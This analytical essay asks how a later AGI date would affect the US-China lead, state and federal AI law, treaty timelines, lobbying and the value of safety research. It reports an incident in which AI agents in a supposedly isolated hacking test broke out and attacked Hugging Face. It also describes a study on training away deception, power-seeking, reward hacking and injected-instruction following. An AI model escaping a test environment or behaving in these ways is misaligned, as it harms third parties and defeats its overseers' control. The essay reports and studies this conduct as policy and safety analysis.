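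If AGI arrives later, controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than controls on finished chips. The AI Futures Project thought that with mediocre enforcement China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that strict enforcement covering equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. It saw the choice as between an American lead that fades to near zero by 2030 and one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. Epoch AI's later analysis suggests the first outcome is too pessimistic for 2030, at least for chips. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 should therefore care most about smuggling and rented compute, while someone who expects it in 2035 should care more about chip-printing machines and memory.

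### What a smaller lead would change

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay that prompted Qian's, Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, unpaced Chinese projects will pull ahead. How long the lead lasts depends on how much each side slows. If the leader is *L* months ahead and moves at a fraction *s* of normal speed while the follower moves at a fraction *f*, the follower catches up after *L*/(*f* − *s*) months.

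| Lead | Leader stops, follower continues at full speed | Leader at half speed, follower at full speed | Leader at half speed, follower at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |

*An illustration: time before the follower catches up. Speeds are relative to each side's normal pace.*

Hobbhahn's imagined company would accept a three-month delay. It could stop for that long with a 6.5-month lead, but not with a two-month lead. The last column may be closer to reality than the others, because a follower that learns from the leader's models has less to copy when the leader slows down. If so, Amodei's limit would be too strict.

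When people in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, she asked how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American anxiety about China depends less on measured gaps than on a general fear of losing. If she is right, the United States may never use a longer lead for safety, and a shorter lead would matter less than the table implies. Supporters of export controls who want the extra time for safety would do well to say in advance how large a lead is enough.

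A smaller lead also reduces the value of plans that rely only on American companies, though a delay of a few years probably wouldn't reduce it by much. If a forecaster raises their estimate of the chance that China leads when AGI arrives from 5% to 15%, a project that works only when an American company leads loses about a tenth of its value. A more immediate weakness is that a Chinese company could reach the same ability half a year after the American leader, and its system could still be unsafe even if the American one were perfectly safe.

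For the same reason, Chinese safety research is already useful while the United States leads. A later AGI date helps mostly by giving that research time to grow. In the earlier worked example, a five-year project has an 18% chance of finishing before AGI if the median AGI date is two years away, and a 56% chance if it is six years away. If the later date also doubles the importance of Chinese decisions, the expected value of building a Chinese safety community rises about sixfold, because the work is about three times as likely to finish in time and twice as valuable if it does. Sharing American safety methods with Chinese companies also helps whether AGI arrives sooner or later, provided the methods don't speed up the development of more powerful AI.

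### Whether near-parity helps or hurts a deal

One view is that equality makes an agreement easier, because neither side can expect to win. The other is that it makes the race worse, because a little extra speed might decide the result.

Suppose the winner of a race to AGI gets everything worth having, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster might ruin both. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning when there is no disaster, it should prefer a deal that splits the gains equally and avoids the disaster only if the risk of disaster is above 44%. At even odds, any risk is enough. But when the race is close, both countries may think they are ahead. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, no split satisfies both unless the risk is above 17%. A close race may also raise the risk of disaster by leaving less time for safety. Near-parity could therefore make a deal more attractive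 and the failure to reach one more dangerous. Trustworthy measurements of the gap would help in either case.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to make the race less dangerous without a deal and without trying to win or slow it. Writing for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, they blame an all-out race on the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their "Rideout" strategy, inspired by how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry, would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military forces.

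In the example, that means leaving the loser with something. If the loser could keep 30% of what was at stake, a United States with a 90% chance of winning would prefer an equal split once the risk of disaster passed 24%, down from 44%. Stronger defences take years to build, so a later AGI would give Rideout more time to work. But Rideout mainly addresses conflict between countries. A company could still lose control of its own AI, and someone who thinks that is the main danger has little reason to put Rideout first.

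Recent diplomacy suggests that the US and China can cooperate modestly without having equally capable AI. In September 2026, when American models were about half a year ahead, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the same time, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

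In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Bessent described this agreement in an interview, but no written statement from the talks included it. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which slows neither of them down. Washington was tightening its chip controls during the same weeks. A verified slowdown would require far more of both sides, and this dialogue gives little evidence about whether they would accept one.

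### How much a Chinese lead would lower the future's value

Forethought thinks China could be ahead by 2035, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and that by 2045 China is as likely to be ahead as the United States. It argues that China would have more time to catch up, and that a later intelligence explosion would depend more on building chips quickly, which may favour China because it may be better at expanding industrial production. This fits reasonably well with the growth calculation above, which gives parity between about 2034 and 2041 if China keeps growing faster.

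The next step in Forethought's argument is more doubtful. Forethought argues that even if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth less with AGI arriving in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. MacAskill's estimate of the future's value without a takeover is about 37% lower for 2045 than for 2035, and Taylor's is about 43% lower once her arithmetic is corrected.

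Suppose China has a 25% chance of leading in 2035 and a 50% chance in 2045, and make the extreme assumption that a future led by China is worth nothing. The expected value of the future then falls by a third, from 75% to 50% of the value of an American-led future, which is a smaller fall than either author estimated. Their figures could still be right if China's chance of leading in 2035 is much lower than 25%, or if authoritarian states would also do great harm when the United States leads. But a slower takeoff and ten more years of learning should partly offset the loss, as Forethought argues.

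A Chinese-led future might also have considerable value. China's government could change over 20 years, and Forethought's own estimates include a serious risk of a coup in the United States. If a Chinese-led future were worth half as much as an American-led one, the same shift in odds would lower the expected value by only 14%. Preventing an AI takeover in 2045 would then do nearly as much good as preventing one in 2035.

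The assumed value of a Chinese-led future hardly matters for the smaller difference between 2027 and the early 2030s. If China's chance of leading rises from 5% to 15%, the expected value falls by about 11% if a Chinese-led future is worth nothing, and by about 5% if it is worth half as much as an American-led one. Either change is too small to outweigh a moderate difference in how much a project reduces takeover risk.

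## What governments could do with a few more years

If AGI comes later, America's lead over China may be smaller, but governments will have had longer to pass laws, staff the agencies that enforce them and negotiate with each other. The extra time helps only if governments use it, and their record since 2025 is mixed.

### Which laws would apply on each date

Three American states have passed safety laws for the companies that build the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois' independent audits begin in 2028. The European Union's AI Act also has duties for "high-risk" AI, which start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated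 products such as medical devices.

| | AGI in mid-2027 | AGI in mid-2029 | AGI in mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | In force | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force for six months | In force | In force |
| Illinois' SB 315 | In force, without audits | In force, with audits | In force, with audits |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Not yet | In force | In force |
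| EU duties for high-risk products | Not yet | In force | In force |
| American president | Trump | Winner of the 2028 election, five months into the term | Same term, final year |
| Congress | Elected in 2026 | Elected in 2028 | Elected in 2030 |

*Assuming that no government repeals, replaces or postpones these laws.*

If AGI arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, every rule in the table would be in force and there would be a new US president. A further delay to 2032 would add no changes that are already scheduled, so any gain would have to come from laws not yet passed.

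Existing laws mostly require disclosure. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are the most useful part of the law if AGI comes soon, because companies may use their strongest models for months before releasing them.

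None of those duties would stop a company from training a more powerful model, and the penalties are small. A repeat violation costs up to $3 million, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate of $47 billion a year. The EU's high-risk duties mainly concern how organisations use AI. Its rules for developers of the most capable general models matter more for AGI and have applied since August 2025.

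The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Passing a strong federal law before January 2029 would also take either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

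Congress could also restrict the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. At a debate in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The harm from such a freeze depends on when AGI arrives. If the freeze began in mid-2027 and AGI arrived that year, states would have had little time to pass new laws even without it. The freeze would do the most damage if AGI arrived in 2029, while it was still in force. If AGI arrived in 2032, the freeze would already have expired, unless Congress had renewed it.

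### How long agreements between countries take

A binding international agreement would probably take longer than a state law. Any estimate of how long depends heavily on the starting date chosen, as three well-known treaties show.

| Treaty | Time from first proposal or warning | Time from start of final talks |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, in force October 1963 | 8 years (first talks, 1955) | 3 months (July 1963) |
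| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force March 1970 | 11 years (Irish proposal, 1958) | 4½ years (American draft, August 1965) |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, in force January 1989 | 14 years (first scientific warning, 1974) | 2 years (December 1986) |

If governments started from nothing in January 2027, the middle column implies a treaty between 2035 and 2041. They arguably started in November 2023, at a summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. Counting from then, a treaty that took as long as the test ban would be in force in early 2032, and one that took as long as either of the other two would be in force in 2035 or 2038.

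The right-hand column is more encouraging. Final talks that opened in January 2027 would produce a treaty by April 2027, early 2029 or mid-2031. If AGI arrived in 2032 instead of 2027, governments could therefore have time to conclude a working treaty, but only if they had already settled the hard questions, such as how each would check that the others comply. The US-China dialogue on AI is nowhere near that stage.

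Sudden alarm also seems to have shortened the last stage. The final test-ban talks opened nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. But Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later played down the discovery's influence.

These treaties are imperfect guides to an agreement on AI. Instruments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, and the negotiators left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. A large training run gives off no such signal, though the data centre that hosts it is hard to hide. Few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and those companies could develop substitutes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a useful AI treaty would have to restrain the leading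 AI powers.

All three are also successes, whereas the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force. But nearly all of the strongest AI comes from two countries, so an agreement could start with far fewer parties than the Montreal Protocol had.

### What the last two years produced

Governments have done more as time has passed. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York has created an office to run the RAISE Act, and its attorney general has announced an AI enforcement unit. The state has also opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems, backed by $55 million. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (The Next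 Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). None of these bodies could have done much if AGI had arrived in 2023.

But opponents also had time in those years to weaken laws that had already passed. New York's governor complained in a memorandum that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor had the legislature bring the act closer to California's law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result "narrower and less punitive" than the bill legislators passed in June 2025.

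Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law that mostly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Just before the first date, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, about seven years after the European Commission's April 2021 proposal.

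Fiefia's bill on advanced AI in Utah would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Companies' voluntary commitments have weakened too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and its new policy does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge became harder to keep as dangerous abilities got nearer and competitors stayed close behind.

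AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. Transparency does make it harder for a company to break a commitment secretly. But Anthropic changed its commitment openly, and a law that enforces a company's own framework offers little protection if the company can rewrite it. The longer AGI takes, the more often companies will have reason to do so. People who expect AGI to arrive later should therefore rely less on voluntary pledges and more on requirements that only a legislature can change.

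### Elapsed time or visible incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Until then, loss of control had been mostly a prediction or a laboratory result. After the attack, politicians could discuss a real incident with a victim without first agreeing on when AGI would come.

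On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The next day, according to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, METR testified to the Senate about incidents involving AI agents. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

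The accord took only 11 weeks because it is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, the RAISE Act will take effect about 19 months after New York's legislature first passed it. If a law responding to the July break-in took as long, it would apply from about February 2028, too late for AGI in 2027 but in time for AGI in 2029.

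The break-in did not cause everything that came after it. California and New York had already passed their laws, and Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft federal bill in June. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Washington Examiner's summary of Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, traces the new push for reform to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

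NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* attributes voters' growing concern about AI to data centre construction and a series of hacks that used AI. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do more harm than good. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion on the risk of an AI takeover.

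The change in the federal proposal is probably the best available measure of what was achieved in the second half of 2026. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. By November, Trahan wanted a federal minimum that left stricter state laws in place, along with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Both the break-in and the election happened between the two versions. The election alone could explain most of the change, because it gave Trahan's party the House and made her less dependent on her Republican co-author.

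More time seems to have helped with drafting, staffing and finding allies, while incidents and elections determined how far politicians would go. If so, the value of a delay depends on how long before AGI the frightening incidents happen. A chip shortage that slowed all progress from 2029 onwards would give governments more time to respond to each incident before more capable AI caused a worse one. A delay followed by a sudden breakthrough might instead add years without alarming incidents, which governments could waste.

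### The political cost of a missed date

Safety advocates also draw criticism when a year they have named passes without AGI. After GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, David Sacks attacked the "doomers" for having predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his full argument.

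This is evidence against a takeoff that had already begun, with one company far ahead, but it does little to show whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2032. Several companies could approach AGI at a similar pace, and Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

Krishnan, Sacks's White House colleague, thought events had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. Mowshowitz (2025) replied in *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that if someone had warned in 1906 of a growing risk of war between the great powers, peace in 1911 would not have shown that the danger was over. He thought Krishnan had a point if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within the several years that matter for policy. GPT-5's performance was also roughly in line with existing trends.

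Mowshowitz didn't defend every forecast. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the true share at about 40% and said people should therefore give Anthropic's projections less weight. That seems fair, since a missed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less about dates. But the case for preparing rests on a chance of AGI that many other people also accept, whatever their track records.

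Others feared that GPT-5's launch would do lasting damage in Washington. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* expected policymakers to see preparing for advanced AI as less urgent, and *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* warned that a false impression that progress had stalled could lead to very poor decisions.

The damage is hard to find in what governments did next. The push against state regulation came before the disappointment. Trump's budget bill contained a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, before GPT-5 appeared (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). California and New York signed their laws while AGI forecasts were lengthening. The change in mood may have kept some bills from being introduced, but that would be difficult to detect.

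When progress sped up in 2026, Sacks still opposed regulation but changed his argument. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". A better forecast would probably never have persuaded an official who opposes regulation whether AI looks slow or fast. The greater concern is officials and legislators with no settled view, who may remember a missed date for longer.

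Advocates can reduce the risk by choosing which claims to make. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says that a median of 15 years instead of six barely changes what to do, but that raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could matter a lot. He would mostly leave disagreements about dates unresolved, and argue hard for short timelines only when the near-term chance is large, for example above 25% within two years. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, a minister who was told it had a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2028 has less reason to feel misled than one who was told to expect it in 2028.

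By that standard, advocates were right to speak up after METR's November report. But several forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If none has appeared by January 2028, opponents of regulation will be able to cite another failed prediction ten months before a presidential election.

### Who gains influence from a delay

In the 2026 midterms, both sides of the debate over AI regulation had well-funded political groups. Public First, funded by Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has backing from the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates held safe seats.

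| | Gains for supporters of regulation | Gains for opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Wiener and the author of Colorado's AI law enter the House | The author of New York's law lost his House primary |
| Money | Public First became a leading single-issue group | Leading the Future plans to keep spending in 2028 |
| Allies | OpenAI's president cancelled a $25 million gift to Leading the Future | Dozens of new or returning members owe it some thanks |

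*From NDTV Profit, except for the 2028 plans, which UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports.*

Newly elected supporters become more useful with time. If voters keep electing Wiener, AGI in 2027 would come during his first term and AGI in 2032 during his third, when he could have real seniority. Fiefia also gained from the defeat of his bill in Utah, unseating a sitting state senator four months after the White House helped to stop it.

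Industry's resources will probably grow faster, though. Earlier estimates put the effective altruism community's growth at 10–25% a year, which would make it at most 2.4 times its present size after four years. AI companies' revenue has more than tripled each year. Even if that growth slowed to 50% a year, their revenue would be five times as large after four years, and they would need only a tiny fraction of it for lobbying.

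Heavy spending did not always win elections in 2026. Public First outspent Leading the Future by $15 million to $8 million in the New York primary and lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Lawmakers may fear voters more than donors while AI is this unpopular.

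The companies also disagree with each other, which helps supporters of regulation but makes them dependent on one of the firms they want to regulate. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and Mowshowitz's *AI #191* described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Advocates who expect a long contest have good reason to look for money that doesn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

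Opponents also have the advantage that blocking a law is easier than passing one. They win by default if nothing passes, so supporters have more to gain from repeated attempts than opponents do. Suppose each two-year Congress has a 25% chance of passing a strong federal law. Supporters get one attempt if AGI arrives at the start of 2029 and three if it arrives at the start of 2033, which raises the chance of at least one success from 25% to 58%.

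But the experience of Colorado and the EU suggests that legislators will sometimes undo earlier laws. If each Congress also has a 25% chance of repealing or severely weakening a law, the chance that a strong law is in force at the start of 2033 falls to 44%. That is still well above 25%, so on these invented numbers a later AGI date favours supporters of regulation, provided they keep enough people in Washington to defend a law after it passes.

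## What safety research could do with a few more years

A later AGI date gives safety researchers more time even if governments waste theirs. The extra years help most with serial research, whose steps must follow one another, because adding staff does little to speed it up. They help less with work that a larger staff could have finished sooner.

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people help. The research can finish in time if AGI is 26 years away, but not if someone brings AGI forward by two years, even if they complete all 900 person-years of the divisible research in exchange.

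Soares meant this as a warning against speeding AI up, but it also implies a limit on what a few extra years can do. If AGI moves from two years away to six, the extra time makes the difference only for chains of work that take between two and six years. Nobody knows how long the hardest chain is, so the extra years still improve the odds. If every length up to 25 years is equally likely, the chance of finishing before AGI arrives rises from 8% to 24%.

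Soares thinks theory is the most serial kind of research. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with a half-finished framework before someone young enough sees the problem in a new way. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats them. Observing how existing models behave is far easier to divide among many people working at once.

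One commenter objected that these examples all come from theoretical work, and that engineering goes much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. How much of the essential work is serial depends largely on whether practical methods that work on today's models can be improved fast enough to stay ahead of each new generation. Very little of it is serial if they can, but much of it may be if aligning superintelligence requires a real theory of how minds pursue goals.

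### How long different research takes

| Research line | What sets the pace | If AGI is two years away | If AGI is six years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and training fixes | Single experiments, which many teams can run at once | Useful results | More results, on newer models |
| Interpretability | New tools build on older ones | Partial tools | Possibly reliable diagnosis |
| Methods for checking research by AI | Trials with human judges, then redesign | First trials | Several rounds of trials |
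| Basic theory and formal guarantees | Concepts must come before methods | Unfinished notes | Probably still unfinished |

*A rough classification.*

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would benefit most from a delay of this size. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also bet that it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. AGI at the end of 2027 would leave no slack for the first goal and come well before the second, while AGI in 2032 would fall within the range for the second. Both timelines may be optimistic. If the 2027 goal takes three times as long as planned, as the slowest company promises in Todd's review did, Anthropic will reach it in about 2033.

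Formal guarantees and basic theory are much further from practical use, and five more years would probably not turn them into a method that a company could apply. The theory includes agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically how any agent reasons and chooses. A commenter on Soares's note said that no one can prove whether a given system is aligned, although proving theorems about simpler, more abstract questions may help people understand alignment.

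Few people work on safety theory, so few could use the extra years to advance it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It counted 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. Theorists often publish elsewhere, but they are also a small share of staff. In McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the organisations still active in agent foundations, other theory and provably safe AI had about 13 full-time staff in total, out of roughly 600 technical staff across the field. For a later AGI date to help theory, funders would first have to pay more people to work on it.

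### What growth alone provides

A later date gives a growing field more people, even if its priorities don't change. Forethought reports growth of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, which would multiply the community's resources by 1.6 to 3.1 over five years.

McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Technical staff had been growing 21% a year. If that continues, there will be about 880 in 2027 and 1,900 in 2031. Counting from January 2027, they would do about 880 person-years of work if AGI arrived at the end of that year, and 6,700 if it arrived at the end of 2031. The four extra years would therefore allow more than seven times as much work on research that can easily be divided among people, but research whose steps must be done in sequence would gain only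 four years.

The true numbers are probably higher. McAleese estimated staff from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. A commenter noticed that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and calculated that he might be missing a third to a half of the field. The count also depends on who qualifies as safety staff. McAleese counted 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson seems to have counted about 200. Her count probably includes people who keep products safe for ordinary users. Even so, Olson (2026) called safety hiring a rounding error in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four leading companies, or 3.4%.

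Research on making AI more capable seems to be growing faster than safety research. One reader of McAleese's count estimated that it grows 30–40% a year. At that rate, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by 30–52% in five years. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* (2025) reports that total staff is growing even faster, 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Their spending on compute is growing threefold and fourfold a year, respectively, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

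Academic publishing has moved the other way, with safety papers rising from 0.3% of those accepted at the three conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, who wouldn't appear in McAleese's count. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracked. The analysis didn't measure relevance to AI takeover, so many of the others may have little to do with it.

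The falling ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is less of a concern when comparing arrival dates. An AGI that arrived in 2032 would be about as capable on arrival as one that arrived in 2027, but the people trying to align it would have several times as much safety research to use. The ratio matters more once AGI exists, because safety researchers then have to keep up with systems that are still improving.

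### Handing unfinished research to AI

Research that humans can't finish before AGI may still be useful if AI can finish it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can serve as a prompt for future AIs doing research. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, and that it held even if AGI was unlikely to arrive late.

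If Nesov is right, the AGI date matters less for slow research. In the earlier worked example, a ten-year project had a 3% chance of finishing when the median date for AGI was two years away and a 31% chance when it was six. Suppose an unfinished project keeps a fifth of its full value because AI can continue it. The project's expected value is 23% of its full value with the two-year median and 45% with the six-year median. The delay therefore doubles the expected value, whereas it would multiply it by ten if unfinished work had no value.

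Replies to the post gave several reasons why the fraction might be much smaller than a fifth. One is that someone has to choose to run the research. A commenter expected company leaders to decide what their AI workforce studies, so a theory those leaders don't respect might never get any attention. He concluded that researchers should put more effort into making their agendas credible, and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy.

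Another commenter thought outsiders could do the research themselves, since they would need only one company to keep selling access to its best models. Others doubted that this access would last, because companies might keep most of their compute for their own research or stop selling models that had become too useful for cyberattacks. Even a three-month wait for public access could leave outsiders far behind once progress accelerates. These problems would be serious for a small theory group, which would need both a strong model and enough computing time to use it.

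A separate problem is that time spent on theory is time not spent testing existing systems or working on policy. For this reason, one critic guessed that short timelines make long research projects about ten times less useful. In the example, if the project kept a tenth of its value instead of a fifth, it would be worth three times as much on the later date as on the earlier one. The same critic suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing, and warned that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research. Other commenters said that the AI might be untrustworthy.

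Nesov's argument is most convincing for agendas that state a problem clearly and include a way to recognise a good answer. If an AI continues the work on such an agenda, its supervisors can check the result rather than take it on trust.

### Automated alignment researchers

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of work, which people may have to do quickly once AI starts speeding up AI development. The best evidence so far that AI could help comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and their automated researchers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

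They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of past research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

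$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The automated researchers had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, and that mean is zero if any one test fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general ability. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

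Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the automated researchers, because they learned from every attempt, while each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed. The winning automated score was also the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, and a human one cost $150.

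The experiment also gives some support both to Nesov's argument and to the critic who worried about entrenching bad ideas, because published human research seems to have guided the AI. Starting a run from a specific human idea didn't improve its results, but all the runs began with a review of human research. When Chen and colleagues removed that review in a test on flattery, the share of improvement fell from 29% to 21%, though with only one run of each kind, the difference could be chance. On flattery, 98% of the automated methods followed one approach from the existing literature.

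In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten failures, so they don't show that an AI could replace most of that training.

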